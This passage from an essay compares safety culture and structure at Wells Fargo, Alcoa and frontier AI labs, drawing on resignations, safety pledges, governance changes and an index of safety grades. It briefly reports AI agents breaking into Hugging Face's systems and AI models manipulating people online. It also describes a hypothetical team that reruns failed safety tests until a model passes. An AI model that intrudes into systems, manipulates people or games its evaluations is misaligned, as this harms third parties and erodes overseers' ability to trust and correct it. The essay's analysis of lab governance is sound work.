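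The directors received little information. In May 2015 they asked how many people had lost their jobs over sales misconduct, and managers told them about 230 dismissals from one investigation. The true total for 2013 and 2014 was about 2,500. The bank's auditors also missed the problem. They rated the culture of the branches "Strong" in both years, based partly on what they saw in committee meetings.

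Decentralization allowed the people who had set the sales goals to judge whether those goals were doing harm, but it didn't create the goals. Structure was a moderator, as it was at BP. Managers had reason to like decentralization because they thought it had helped the bank get through the 2008 financial crisis. Wells Fargo kept a risky structure partly because the bank had done well, whereas some other banks repeated their mistakes after heavy losses.

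Structure doesn't explain everything, though. The investigations unit was independent of the branches and had identified the cause in 2004, but it had no power over the goals, and executives elsewhere habitually deferred to Tolstedt. In the game with the corroded pipe, managers act if both engineers report it, but when several regional leaders at Wells Fargo complained, senior managers assumed they were just bargaining for easier goals.

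### Seven years under the asset cap

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets, as Banking Dive reports. To have the cap lifted, the bank had to make its board more effective, improve how it managed risk and compliance across the company, and have an outside firm review the work. It also had to replace three directors, according to Independent Banker's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

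The asset cap held back Wells Fargo's growth. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* found that the bank's assets barely changed while other large American banks increased theirs by between 18.5% and 141.8%. The Federal Reserve (2025) removed the cap on 3 June 2025, after checking the bank's improvements itself, but left the other requirements of its 2018 order in force.

Many of the reforms had started before the cap. In 2016 the bank moved 4,100 risk staff from its business divisions to the central risk department and planned to move another 1,100 the next year. It raised the fixed share of branch employees' pay, based their bonuses on customer service, and began emailing customers to confirm that they had authorized new accounts.

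These changes to structure and incentives make a repeat less likely, but they don't show that branch staff would now refuse to cheat if the old goals came back. The cap also reduced the bank's reward for attracting deposits, since deposits add to its assets. Good conduct in those years would be weak evidence of a durable culture, because the bank had less to gain from the kind of selling that caused the trouble.

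## Did culture change make Alcoa safer?

Unlike the senior managers at Wells Fargo, who discouraged bad news about their branches, Paul O'Neill demanded bad news when he ran the aluminium producer Alcoa. He became its chief executive in 1987 and was later US Treasury secretary. His years at Alcoa are probably the best-known case of a leader deliberately making a large company safer, and popular accounts usually describe them as a change of culture.

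### What O'Neill changed

In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Paul H. O'Neill, MPA* (2017), O'Neill recalls that Alcoa was already among the best 20% or so at avoiding injuries when he took over. He announced a goal of zero injuries.

He described many of his methods in a 2001 speech, reported in ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001). The table sorts the main steps.

| What O'Neill did | Culture, structure or incentive? |
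|---|---|
| Made zero injuries the company's first goal | culture |
| Replaced the word "accident" with "incident", so that people would look for causes | culture |
| Had the heads of 26 business units phone him after every injury that cost a day's work | structure (a reporting duty) and incentive (they hated making the call) |
| Gave workers his home number in case managers didn't fix a hazard | structure (a way round managers) and incentive |
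| Aimed to analyse each incident and apply the lesson worldwide within four days | structure |
| Expected supervisors to fix hazards the same day, not budget for them next year | structure |
| Told finance staff he would fire anyone who calculated what safety saved | culture, backed by an incentive |
| Dismissed an executive who had hidden a gas leak | incentive |

Only the first two steps are purely cultural. O'Neill wanted employees to see safety as a matter of human value rather than money, but he backed even that message with a threat of dismissal. He also said caring about safety was "not nearly enough" without a process to get results. Hopkins would agree with most of this.

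But the new structure came from O'Neill's own beliefs. Earlier, at International Paper, he had tried to work out why organizations with apparently the same resources got different results, and he had studied the chemical company DuPont because of its safety record. As with Shell's contract at the Korean shipyard, someone had to care about injuries before the rules changed.

The system had a weakness. *How Paul O'Neill Fought For Safety At Alcoa* (Burkus, 2020) describes a carbon monoxide leak at a Mexican plant, after which 150 people needed treatment. An executive kept it secret. O'Neill learned of it at a shareholder meeting from a Benedictine nun, whose order had bought fifty shares so that she could raise it there. He sent a team to investigate and dismissed the executive two days after the team reached its conclusions. The dismissal gave other managers a reason not to hide injuries.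 But a manager who must answer to the chief executive for every injury also has a reason to hide them, and neither the phone calls nor the home number had alerted O'Neill to the leak.

### Correcting the figures

Alcoa usually measured safety by its lost-workday rate, which counts, per 100 full-time workers, the injuries and illnesses that led to at least one day away from work. In his speech, O'Neill gave a rate of 1.86 for 1987. The figures from 2000 onwards come from Alcoa's sustainability report for 2004. The 1992 figure is calculated from a press release, Alcoa (2003), which reported a rate of 0.121, down 85% from 1992.

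| Year | Alcoa | US manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1.86 | – |
| 1992 | about 0.81 | – |
| 2000 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 2001 | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| 2002 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| 2003 | 0.12 | 1.6 |
| 2004 | 0.09 | – |

O'Neill stepped down as chief executive in 1999 but was still chairman in February 2000, according to Alcoa (2000). These different end dates may explain why New Equipment Digest gives a final rate of 0.23 rather than 0.18. By either figure, the rate fell by roughly 90%.

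Other accounts of Alcoa's safety record are less accurate. Values Driven Achievement quotes Charles Duhigg's *The Power of Habit*, which says that almost every Alcoa plant used to have at least one accident a week. At a rate of 1.86 lost-workday injuries per 100 workers a year, a plant would need about 2,800 workers to have one such injury a week. Alcoa's fact book for 1989 lists 61,000 employees at 152 plants and offices, an average of about 400 at each. Duhigg's statement can be true only if it includes injuries too minor to cost a day's work.

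Duhigg also says Alcoa's injury rate fell to a twentieth of the American average. In 2000, its lost-workday rate was about an eleventh of the manufacturing average. Its rate for all recordable injuries, which include those needing medical treatment or a change of duties, was about a third of the manufacturing average (2.89 compared with 9.0).

Alcoa also made a mistake in its press release, claiming nearly 600 fewer lost-workday injuries so far in 2003 than in 1992. At the 1992 rate, even a workforce of 61,000 would have had fewer than 500 in a whole year. The company probably meant 600 fewer than its much larger 2003 workforce would have had at the 1992 rate.

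The release also cites the 372 of 486 sites that had no lost workdays in the past year as proof that zero is attainable. The average site had about 260 employees, so a rate of 0.121 implies an average of 0.32 injuries per site a year. If every site had been average, about 73% would have had none by chance, compared with the actual 77%.

### Fewer injuries or fewer reports?

Alcoa's lost-workday rate was an eleventh of the rate for American manufacturing, but its recordable injury rate was a third, which suggests that the lost-workday rate exaggerates Alcoa's lead. In 2000, about 22% of recordable injuries in American manufacturing led to at least one lost workday, compared with only 6% at Alcoa. Alcoa's injuries may have been milder, or it may have given light duties to injured workers who would have taken time off at other companies. In the PSNet interview, O'Neill accuses hospitals of using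 light duties this way, a "wonderful dodge" in which a nurse who hurts her back sits at a desk for a few days instead of taking time off.

Some injuries may never have reached the records. Chasnoff (2004), in *Workers endure harsh conditions*, reports that in 2001 Alcoa fired a workers' committee in Ciudad Acuña, Mexico, and then 186 people it suspected of sympathizing. People who fear losing their jobs may well keep quiet about a minor injury. One employee's wife also alleged that live wires had electrocuted a technician there and that Alcoa had attributed his death to natural causes. The same year, an accident put six workers in hospital at a Brazilian company that Alcoa partly owned, and IndustriALL's *Workplace accident in Brazil* accused the management of refusing to tell the union anything.

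Underreporting could explain part of the fall in minor injuries, but it is unlikely to explain a 90% fall in the overall rate. For that, Alcoa's staff would have had to hide about nine in ten injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, across hundreds of sites, without the company's critics noticing.

### A different mix of plants

Alcoa more than doubled in size, from 61,000 employees in 1989 to 142,000 in 2000, and some of the new jobs were less dangerous than smelting. By 2004 more than 15,000 people in Acuña were assembling wiring for cars. But even if none of the 81,000 additional employees had ever been hurt, and the original 61,000 had gone on getting hurt at the 1987 rate, the company's rate would have fallen only to:

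1.86 × 61,000 / 142,000 = 0.80

The actual rate was 0.18, so growth alone can't explain the improvement, although Alcoa may also have closed or sold some of its more dangerous plants.

The national trend doesn't explain Alcoa's improvement. According to the Boston Fed, American workplace injuries began to fall in 1992 and reached a record low in 2001. By 1992 Alcoa had already cut its lost-workday rate by more than half. Its lead was less striking from 2000 to 2003, with a fall of 33% compared with 20% for American manufacturing.

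Other aluminium producers would be a fairer comparison than manufacturing as a whole. The closest evidence comes from plants that Alcoa bought, including those of its rival Reynolds Metals in 2000. According to Alcoa's letter to shareholders for 2001, the published rate of 0.16 left out recent acquisitions. But the 2004 sustainability report lists 417 lost-workday injuries for 2001, when Alcoa had 129,000 employees. That is 0.32 per 100 employees, twice the published rate. The same calculation for 2004 gives 0.10, close to the published 0.09. This method is rough because official rates use hours worked rather than headcount, but it suggests that the acquired plants had much higher injury rates than Alcoa's own and improved quickly after Alcoa bought them.

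Alcoa also spent $293 million on health and safety equipment and facilities from 2000 to 2002, which it says went towards raising standards at the companies it had bought. Equipment and expertise helped at older plants too. At San Ciprián in Spain, incidents from lifting and awkward movements fell by 99% between 1992 and 2004, as the plant set up an ergonomics laboratory, hired a full-time specialist and bought a $70,000 device to record how people moved.

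O'Neill was also lucky in his timing. The American price of aluminium nearly doubled, from 56 cents a pound in 1986 to $1.10 in 1988. Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries rise with a firm's debt, which suggests that a rule of fixing every hazard immediately is easier to keep in a boom. The boom can't be the whole explanation, though, because the price dropped by a fifth in 1989 and Alcoa's recordable injury rate kept falling every year until at least 2004.

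### After O'Neill left

O'Neill predicted that Alcoa's safety process would "last long after they forget who I am". The lost-workday rate fell by about 16% a year both from 1987 to 2000 and from 2000 to 2004. Alcoa reported that it stayed level in 2005. In the interview published in 2017, O'Neill, who still checked the rate every day, put it at 0.07.

The improvement outlasted the chief executive who started it. That is weaker evidence of a durable culture than it seems, because his structure and incentives stayed in place too. His successor, Alain Belda, also watched the injury rate every day and began publishing it in real time. To show that the culture was durable, safe habits would have to survive under a chief executive who stopped asking about injuries and started rewarding output instead.

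Deaths were harder to eliminate. Nine employees and contractors died at work in 2000. Alcoa's report for 2003 describes the best injury rates in the company's history but also four deaths, and puts new emphasis on unlikely but catastrophic events. Three people died in 2004, and six in 2006, according to Alcoa's report for that year. These numbers are too small to show a trend, but deaths didn't fall to almost zero as the injury rate did.

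Many of the injuries Alcoa prevented came from hazards that rarely kill people. About a third of its lost-workday injuries in 2000 were ergonomic, such as strained backs. Better lifting equipment prevents those injuries but not electrocutions or explosions. BP's experience had already shown that a falling injury rate can be misleading.

### The programmes nobody writes about

People tell the Alcoa story because it went well, and O'Neill had looked to DuPont for the same reason. Research on safety programmes often has this flaw. In *Driving Toward "0"*, Whiting and Bennett (2003) asked safety executives at 68 companies, mostly large manufacturers, about 23 recommended practices. Lost-time injuries at these companies had fallen by more than 40% in three years, but 84% of the companies used all 23 practices, so there were few others to compare them with. Recordable injuries, a broader measure,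 fell by only 23%. Here too, the larger drop was in lost-time injuries, where companies can lower the count by giving injured workers light duties.

BP had a success at its Carson refinery, where the manager backed his promises with money for repairs, and a failure at Texas City, where a programme for reporting warning signs came with no resources to act on them. O'Neill's rule about fixing hazards the same day made Alcoa more like Carson. This suggests that encouraging people to speak up works better when someone pays for the repairs, though three cases are too few to prove it.

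A hospital that borrowed O'Neill's ideas kept a clearer count of harm. Rick Shannon, a doctor who had studied at Alcoa's in-house university, ran three intensive care units at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh. By O'Neill's account, catheter infections there fell from 39 among 1,789 patients to one among 1,800 after staff agreed on a single way to insert and look after catheters. The drop is far too large to be chance, but like the Michigan project, the hospital's effort had no comparison group. O'Neill expected other hospitals to copy the approach and found it strange that they didn't.

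A convincing study of a safety turnaround would choose its companies before anyone knew whether their safety would improve. It would survey workers before the programme began, track bonuses and spending on equipment, and count injuries that are hard to hide, such as deaths and amputations. A company that keeps buying plants, as Alcoa did, would be a good subject because researchers could compare each new plant with similar ones the company hadn't yet bought.

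Some of the records needed to answer this question exist. *Piecewise exponential models to assess the influence of job-specific experience* used data on 81,301 hourly workers at 207 American sites of a global aluminium company, which had logged every injury since 1989. Earlier studies by the same research group had found that injuries were more common where workers were less engaged. Adding culture surveys, spending figures and the purchase dates of machines to such records would help separate the effect of new habits from that of new machines.

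Testing durability would be harder, because the company would have to stop the phone calls and lift the threat of dismissal while researchers kept counting injuries. No responsible company would do that as an experiment, so researchers would have to wait for a new owner or chief executive who cared less about safety.

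## What do events at AI labs show about culture and structure?

Alcoa's safety habits were never tested under a chief executive who cared less about them. Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, have changed leaders, owners and safety policies within a few years. Some of their researchers think the technology could kill everyone, so it matters whether the labs stay cautious under pressure. Four of these changes can serve as rough natural experiments.

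### Different owners, similar pressures

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Google DeepMind belongs to Google. Meta, which owns Facebook, and Elon Musk's xAI also build frontier models.

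The labs can all lose customers to a rival with a better model, and they compete for the same few researchers. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) reports that at least seven researchers left OpenAI for Meta in one summer.

Computing is also extremely expensive. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. The leases alone are more than three times the cash. Such commitments work somewhat like debt, because Anthropic must pay them whether or not a new model is safe to sell.

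| Event | What changed | What stayed much the same | Prediction if structure and incentives decide | Prediction if culture has its own force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, 2023 | the leader | staff, products, investors | the board prevails unless money pulls staff the other way | staff follow their loyalties, whatever their financial stake |
| OpenAI leavers found Anthropic, 2021 | people and legal form | technology, rivals, job market | the two labs become alike as their pressures converge | a difference lasts |
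| Labs rewrite their safety pledges, by 2026 | strength of competition | most leaders and owners | every lab weakens its pledge | the more cautious labs hold out |
| OpenAI restructures, 2025; Anthropic files to go public, 2026 | investors' claims and votes | chief executives, products | conduct follows the new owners' interests | conduct stays much the same |

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarizes an *Atlantic* article that drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to the article, the board had found that Altman was not forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the company's safety review rules for new products. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and also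 a director, told three other directors that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button" for AGI, meaning AI that could match people at most work.

OpenAI's board had legal authority to dismiss Altman, and no shareholder could overrule it. But more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

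OpenAI's board had formal authority over Altman but failed to keep him out, which is hard to explain if reporting lines settle such matters. Hopkins could attribute this to incentives. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal could have collapsed without Altman. A cultural explanation is that they trusted Altman and shared his idea of the company's purpose, and the board gave them little reason to change their minds.

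The letter also resembled the engineers' game. Signing alone would have been risky, but once most colleagues had signed, holding out may have felt riskier. Even Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal days earlier, signed the letter.

Comparing new employees, who had few shares to sell, with long-serving staff could help separate the effect of money from that of loyalty. But more than 90% of the staff signed, so even a full list of names and shareholdings would include few non-signers to compare. The episode does show that a board's power to dismiss a chief executive depends on enough employees being willing to stay afterwards.

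### Leaving to start a rival

Two years before Altman's dismissal, a group of OpenAI researchers and managers left to found Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, became Anthropic's chief executive. If the people most worried about safety moved, this sorting should have made Anthropic more cautious and OpenAI less so.

Some of this sorting continued in May 2024, when Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned and joined Anthropic. The team was meant to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI had publicly pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. Leike complained, as quoted in Lawfare, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. Altman replied that Leike was right and the company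 had a lot more to do.

Leike blamed culture, though his most concrete complaint was about how the company allocated computing power. Hopkins would say that the company gave new products more of it because it valued them more. Someone who favors cultural explanations could reply that somebody chose that allocation despite a public promise, and that a company with different beliefs might have kept the promise.

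Leike was one of many people to leave OpenAI. *OpenAI 2024-2025* also lists the departures of the chief scientist, the chief technology officer, the chief research officer and the heads of two other safety-related teams. Anthropic has kept more of its founders, and seven of them will hold special voting power after it goes public, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026). In the Silicon Valley study, firms were much more likely to keep their original model while a founder was in charge. But Altman, also a founder, still runs OpenAI, so a founder's presence alone can't explain a difference between the two companies.

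OpenAI has also grown so fast that most of its staff must have learned its culture recently. David Robinson, a safety employee who resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years, called himself one of the company's longest-serving employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Many current employees can't have signed the 2023 letter.

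### Is Anthropic more careful?

The most detailed public comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 2026. The table shows five of the nine. "Existential safety" covers plans to keep AI from causing human extinction or escaping human control for good.

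| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |

Anthropic got the highest grade in the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety assessment. It received a C, while the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In the winter 2025 edition, it tied with OpenAI at C+. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that the top performers had widened their lead over the rest in that edition.

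These grades depend on openness as well as safety. The institute sent each company a questionnaire, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. The five companies that answered took the top five places in 2026. If answering had nothing to do with the grade, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. xAI had always answered before, but it didn't this time and fell from fourth place to seventh. Careful companies may also be more open, or reviewers may be unable to give credit for practices they don't know about.

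The index also counts structure as part of safety. Judging by the letter grades, about 60% of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from two of the six domains, governance and information sharing. The governance grade covers a company's legal form and its whistleblowing policies. Using these grades to show that structure makes labs safer would therefore partly compare structure with itself. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to measure.

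The reviewers' findings on whistleblowing are more informative about culture because they compare policies with conduct. Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but the company was enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing it. The reviewers also found that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's records didn't match their policies, but they didn't make this criticism of Anthropic.

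Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is some of the best evidence that a lab can keep to its values when incentives oppose them, though such a refusal may also help attract customers and scarce researchers. Anthropic's restraint has limits. It had earlier dropped a ban on military use, as did OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. When an interviewer asked Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the model.

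Serious incidents would be a better measure of safety than grades, but there are few of them. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team that August, thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic had no incident as severe as OpenAI's (Benton 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). One major incident at one company is too little data to rule this out statistically.

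### Pledges that depend on rivals

Several labs once promised to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards to contain. According to the Future of Life Institute, four have since weakened or dropped that promise.

| Company | The promise now, as the index's reviewers describe it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | version 3.0 of its policy says it will consider a pause, depending on what competitors do |
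| OpenAI | its framework leaves room to adjust requirements in response to competitors |
| Google DeepMind | it has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions |
| Meta | it has retreated from its pause commitments |

The usual reason for not pausing alone is that a careful lab would hand the lead to a less careful one. This argument is serious, because if customers and researchers move to a rival, a pause may achieve little and may leave the more reckless company in charge of the most powerful models. But every lab can make this argument, and they can't all be more careful than the others. The reviewers think that promises that lapse when competitors behave badly encourage a race to the bottom.

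The four companies have different owners, leaders and legal forms, but they all moved in the same direction, as a theory of shared incentives predicts. This also fits Gibbons and Henderson's model, in which people break promises once the temptation is large enough.

Two other explanations are possible. Labs may copy one another, and one reviewer thinks Anthropic's retreat undermined safety frameworks everywhere. But OpenAI published its looser framework in April 2025, before Anthropic's version 3.0, so Anthropic can't have started the trend. The labs may also have learned that their early pledges were unworkable. Some of the new frameworks are more thorough in other ways. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation and models that run only inside the company, and Anthropic has promised independent audits, although the reviewers found that it had not yet had one.

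Anthropic still had the highest grade for its framework after weakening it, so the rewritten pledges don't show that the labs have become alike. Pressure may have lowered standards at every lab without closing the gap between them, as at the invented plants North and South. A cautious culture may have kept Anthropic ahead of its rivals but not at its original standard. For someone worried about a catastrophe, the absolute level of safety standards matters more than Anthropic's lead.

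Amodei has called for the whole AI industry to slow down together, and Altman has backed the plan, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). If each lab would slow down once it was sure the others would too, outside checks and a little trust could be enough, as with the two engineers who both preferred to report the pipe. If a lab would secretly carry on while the others slowed down, trust would make matters worse, and only enforcement would help. Nobody outside the labs can tell which is true. By June 2026, the companies had not said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Benton points out that companies that agreed to hold back together could also face antitrust lawsuits.

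### Who controls the labs now?

OpenAI restructured in 2025 as a for-profit corporation controlled, "at least on paper", by a nonprofit foundation, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025*. The change removed the cap on investors' returns, which gave them more to gain from growth. *OpenAI 2024-2025* also notes that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" in the process. Someone who doubts that culture has independent force would expect OpenAI to act more boldly after the change, but competition was also increasing, so it would be hard to attribute any particular launch to the restructuring. OpenAI has also put off its stock market listing until 2027, according to Wiredesk's *Anthropic files confidential S-1 for IPO, plans super-voting shares to shield founders* (2026).

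Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, with a structure meant to keep ordinary shareholders from controlling it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven founders' holding company owns a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose this control once the holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

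This design should protect Anthropic from shareholders who want faster profits. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so they personally gain less from a higher share price. But Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust could be in the same position as OpenAI's board in 2023, with formal authority that leaders and staff can defeat. He also thinks the trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety.

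The voting rules also don't remove the pressure of competition, so founders whom no shareholder can dismiss may still feel they have to hurry. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the filing claims that the company will lose to competitors if it fails to do so.

Research on other industries gives conflicting hints about what will happen after the listing. American coal mines became less safe under publicly traded owners, but Li and colleagues found no clear change in employees' reviews after firms went public. Anthropic's filing is less than two months old, and OpenAI's new structure has existed for about a year, so it is too early to learn much from either.

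Formal checks on launches are weak at several labs. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which body could stop a launch without the executives' agreement. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed the company's own safety tests, although its leaders were free to go ahead. They may have cared about the results, or they may have feared the reaction to another failure so soon after the break-in at Hugging Face. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what they said to each other and whether they would have made the same choice if the break-in had not just happened.

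### Why people resign

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Like the Italian bank employees who changed branches, Coxon could compare two workplaces from the inside. His criticism of both suggests that any differences he saw between them were small compared with the danger, though he is only one person.

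He also gave up his equity to leave, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. He blamed incentives, telling Mills that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon, speaking for himself. He put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) safe. Anthropic seems to tolerate bad news better than Wells Fargo did, since a senior manager can say this openly, though acting on the warning would be harder.

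Benton says many of his former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified of the systems they are building. He thinks competition makes every lab spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Workers at BP's Texas City refinery were also exceptionally afraid of a catastrophe before the explosion, and the refinery kept running. If Benton is right, many people at Anthropic already hold the beliefs that a culture campaign would try to teach, and those beliefs haven't been enough to stop the race between labs.

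Robinson's view is closer to the Columbia board's. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), so he had more reason than most at OpenAI to believe in written rules. But The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the culture and thought the company was moving from one launch to the next too fast to take enough care.

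Robinson particularly objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He called this trial and error and said it guarantees periodic failures, which get bigger as the systems get more capable. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's defence, which is that AI improves gradually, so the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI first withheld GPT-2, an early model, for fear of misuse, but now regards that caution as out of proportion to what the model could do.

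This belief is a good example of what Schein called a basic assumption. It seemed to work for years, and new employees learn from it how to think about risk. NASA's engineers grew similarly confident with each flight that survived falling foam. The belief also suits a company that earns money from product launches, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI launches quickly because of the belief or holds it because launching quickly makes money.

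Robinson wanted labs to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Much of that is structure rather than culture. A lab that adopted the plants' habits without the nuclear industry's regulator, peer inspections and shared insurance would have to maintain them while its rivals moved faster.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are mostly technical and structural, and they don't address Robinson's complaint about pace, though the shelved launch partly does.

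At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, said outsiders couldn't judge the dismissals without knowing what kind of information was involved. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a lab has to protect its secrets. But if employees suspect the three lost their jobs for raising concerns, they may speak up less, whatever the real reason was.

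Resignation letters are also a biased sample, because satisfied employees rarely publish essays about their jobs. Some turnover is normal at any young firm, so to know whether safety staff are leaving unusually fast, we would need the number of departures by team and year, along with the size of each team.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged more employees who put safety first to follow Coxon and Robinson in leaving the frontier labs (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes gives way to the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects each company's claim that it must win because only it will use the technology morally. Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and he wants some of these people to join it or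 similar groups.

His advice could make the labs less careful. Suppose 30% of a lab's employees would support delaying a risky launch, and half of them leave. Only about 18% of the remaining employees would support a delay (15 out of 85), and the lab's next recruits may resemble the people who stayed. Schneider described this kind of attrition. Bengio would presumably answer that these employees have little influence anyway. Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept the race and try to do their own part as safely as they can.

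Employees who leave can also put pressure on a company from outside. Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). But people who resign one at a time are easy to replace. A joint threat to leave, like the one that brought Altman back in 2023, might work better against a dangerous launch. Its organizers would have to persuade colleagues whose shares would lose value if the launch stopped, whereas in 2023 both loyalty and money gave employees reason to join.

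## How should outsiders assess the culture of an AI lab?

To judge whether a lab's caution would last, regulators, customers and investors have to rely on resignation letters, what the lab publishes, what leaks, and what it lets an inspector see.

The evidence outsiders should look for depends partly on whether culture has causal force of its own. If culture only mirrors structure and incentives, an assessor can read documents and skip most of the interviews. The documents should show who can stop a launch, who can overrule that person, what bonuses and share grants reward, and who can dismiss the chief executive. If culture has force of its own, evidence of how people at the lab behave adds information that the documents leave out.

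Outsiders can assess a lab without first settling whether culture has causal force of its own. It makes sense to start with structure and incentives, because structural facts are easier to check and incentives clearly affect safety in other industries. Deciding how much to infer from a lab's conduct is harder.

### Conduct that the rules don't explain

| What to look for | Why it may reveal culture | What else could explain it |
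|---|---|---|
| A costly choice under pressure, such as a delayed launch | the lab gave up money or a lead over rivals | fear of bad publicity, regulators or lawsuits |
| How managers treat people who raise concerns | managers have discretion that no policy removes | the person may have broken other rules |
| Who gets promoted | promotions show what managers value in practice | objectors may work in teams with few senior jobs |
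| Different habits in teams under the same rules | the rules are the same, so they can't explain the difference | different work or deadlines |

The last row applies the test of variation within one company. Suppose two teams test models for dangerous abilities under the same written procedure. One reports every failure, and the other reruns a failed test until the model passes. An inspector could find this difference by comparing the test logs with the reports that reached management. The inspector should also compare the teams' deadlines, which might explain the difference, because the regions at Wells Fargo had different goals as well as different habits.

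Promotions are easy to count. Suppose 30% of employees at a certain level are promoted within two years, but none of the ten who formally objected to a launch were. If objecting made no difference, the chance of none being promoted would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. As with the refinery engineers who never became managers, this pattern would be an incentive as well as a sign of culture.

Judging how a lab treats its critics usually requires confidential files. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had good reason to dismiss three safety researchers in 2026, but an inspector who read the records might be able to. Because a lab can be polite to a critic and still ignore the criticism, the inspector should also check how the lab handled the concern.

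### How much should a delayed launch count?

An invented example shows how to weigh such evidence. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a lab's safety norms would hold under serious commercial pressure. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the norms are firm) / (chance if they are weak)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab has strong norms, and the lab then publishes a statement of its values. If labs with weak norms are just as likely to publish one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

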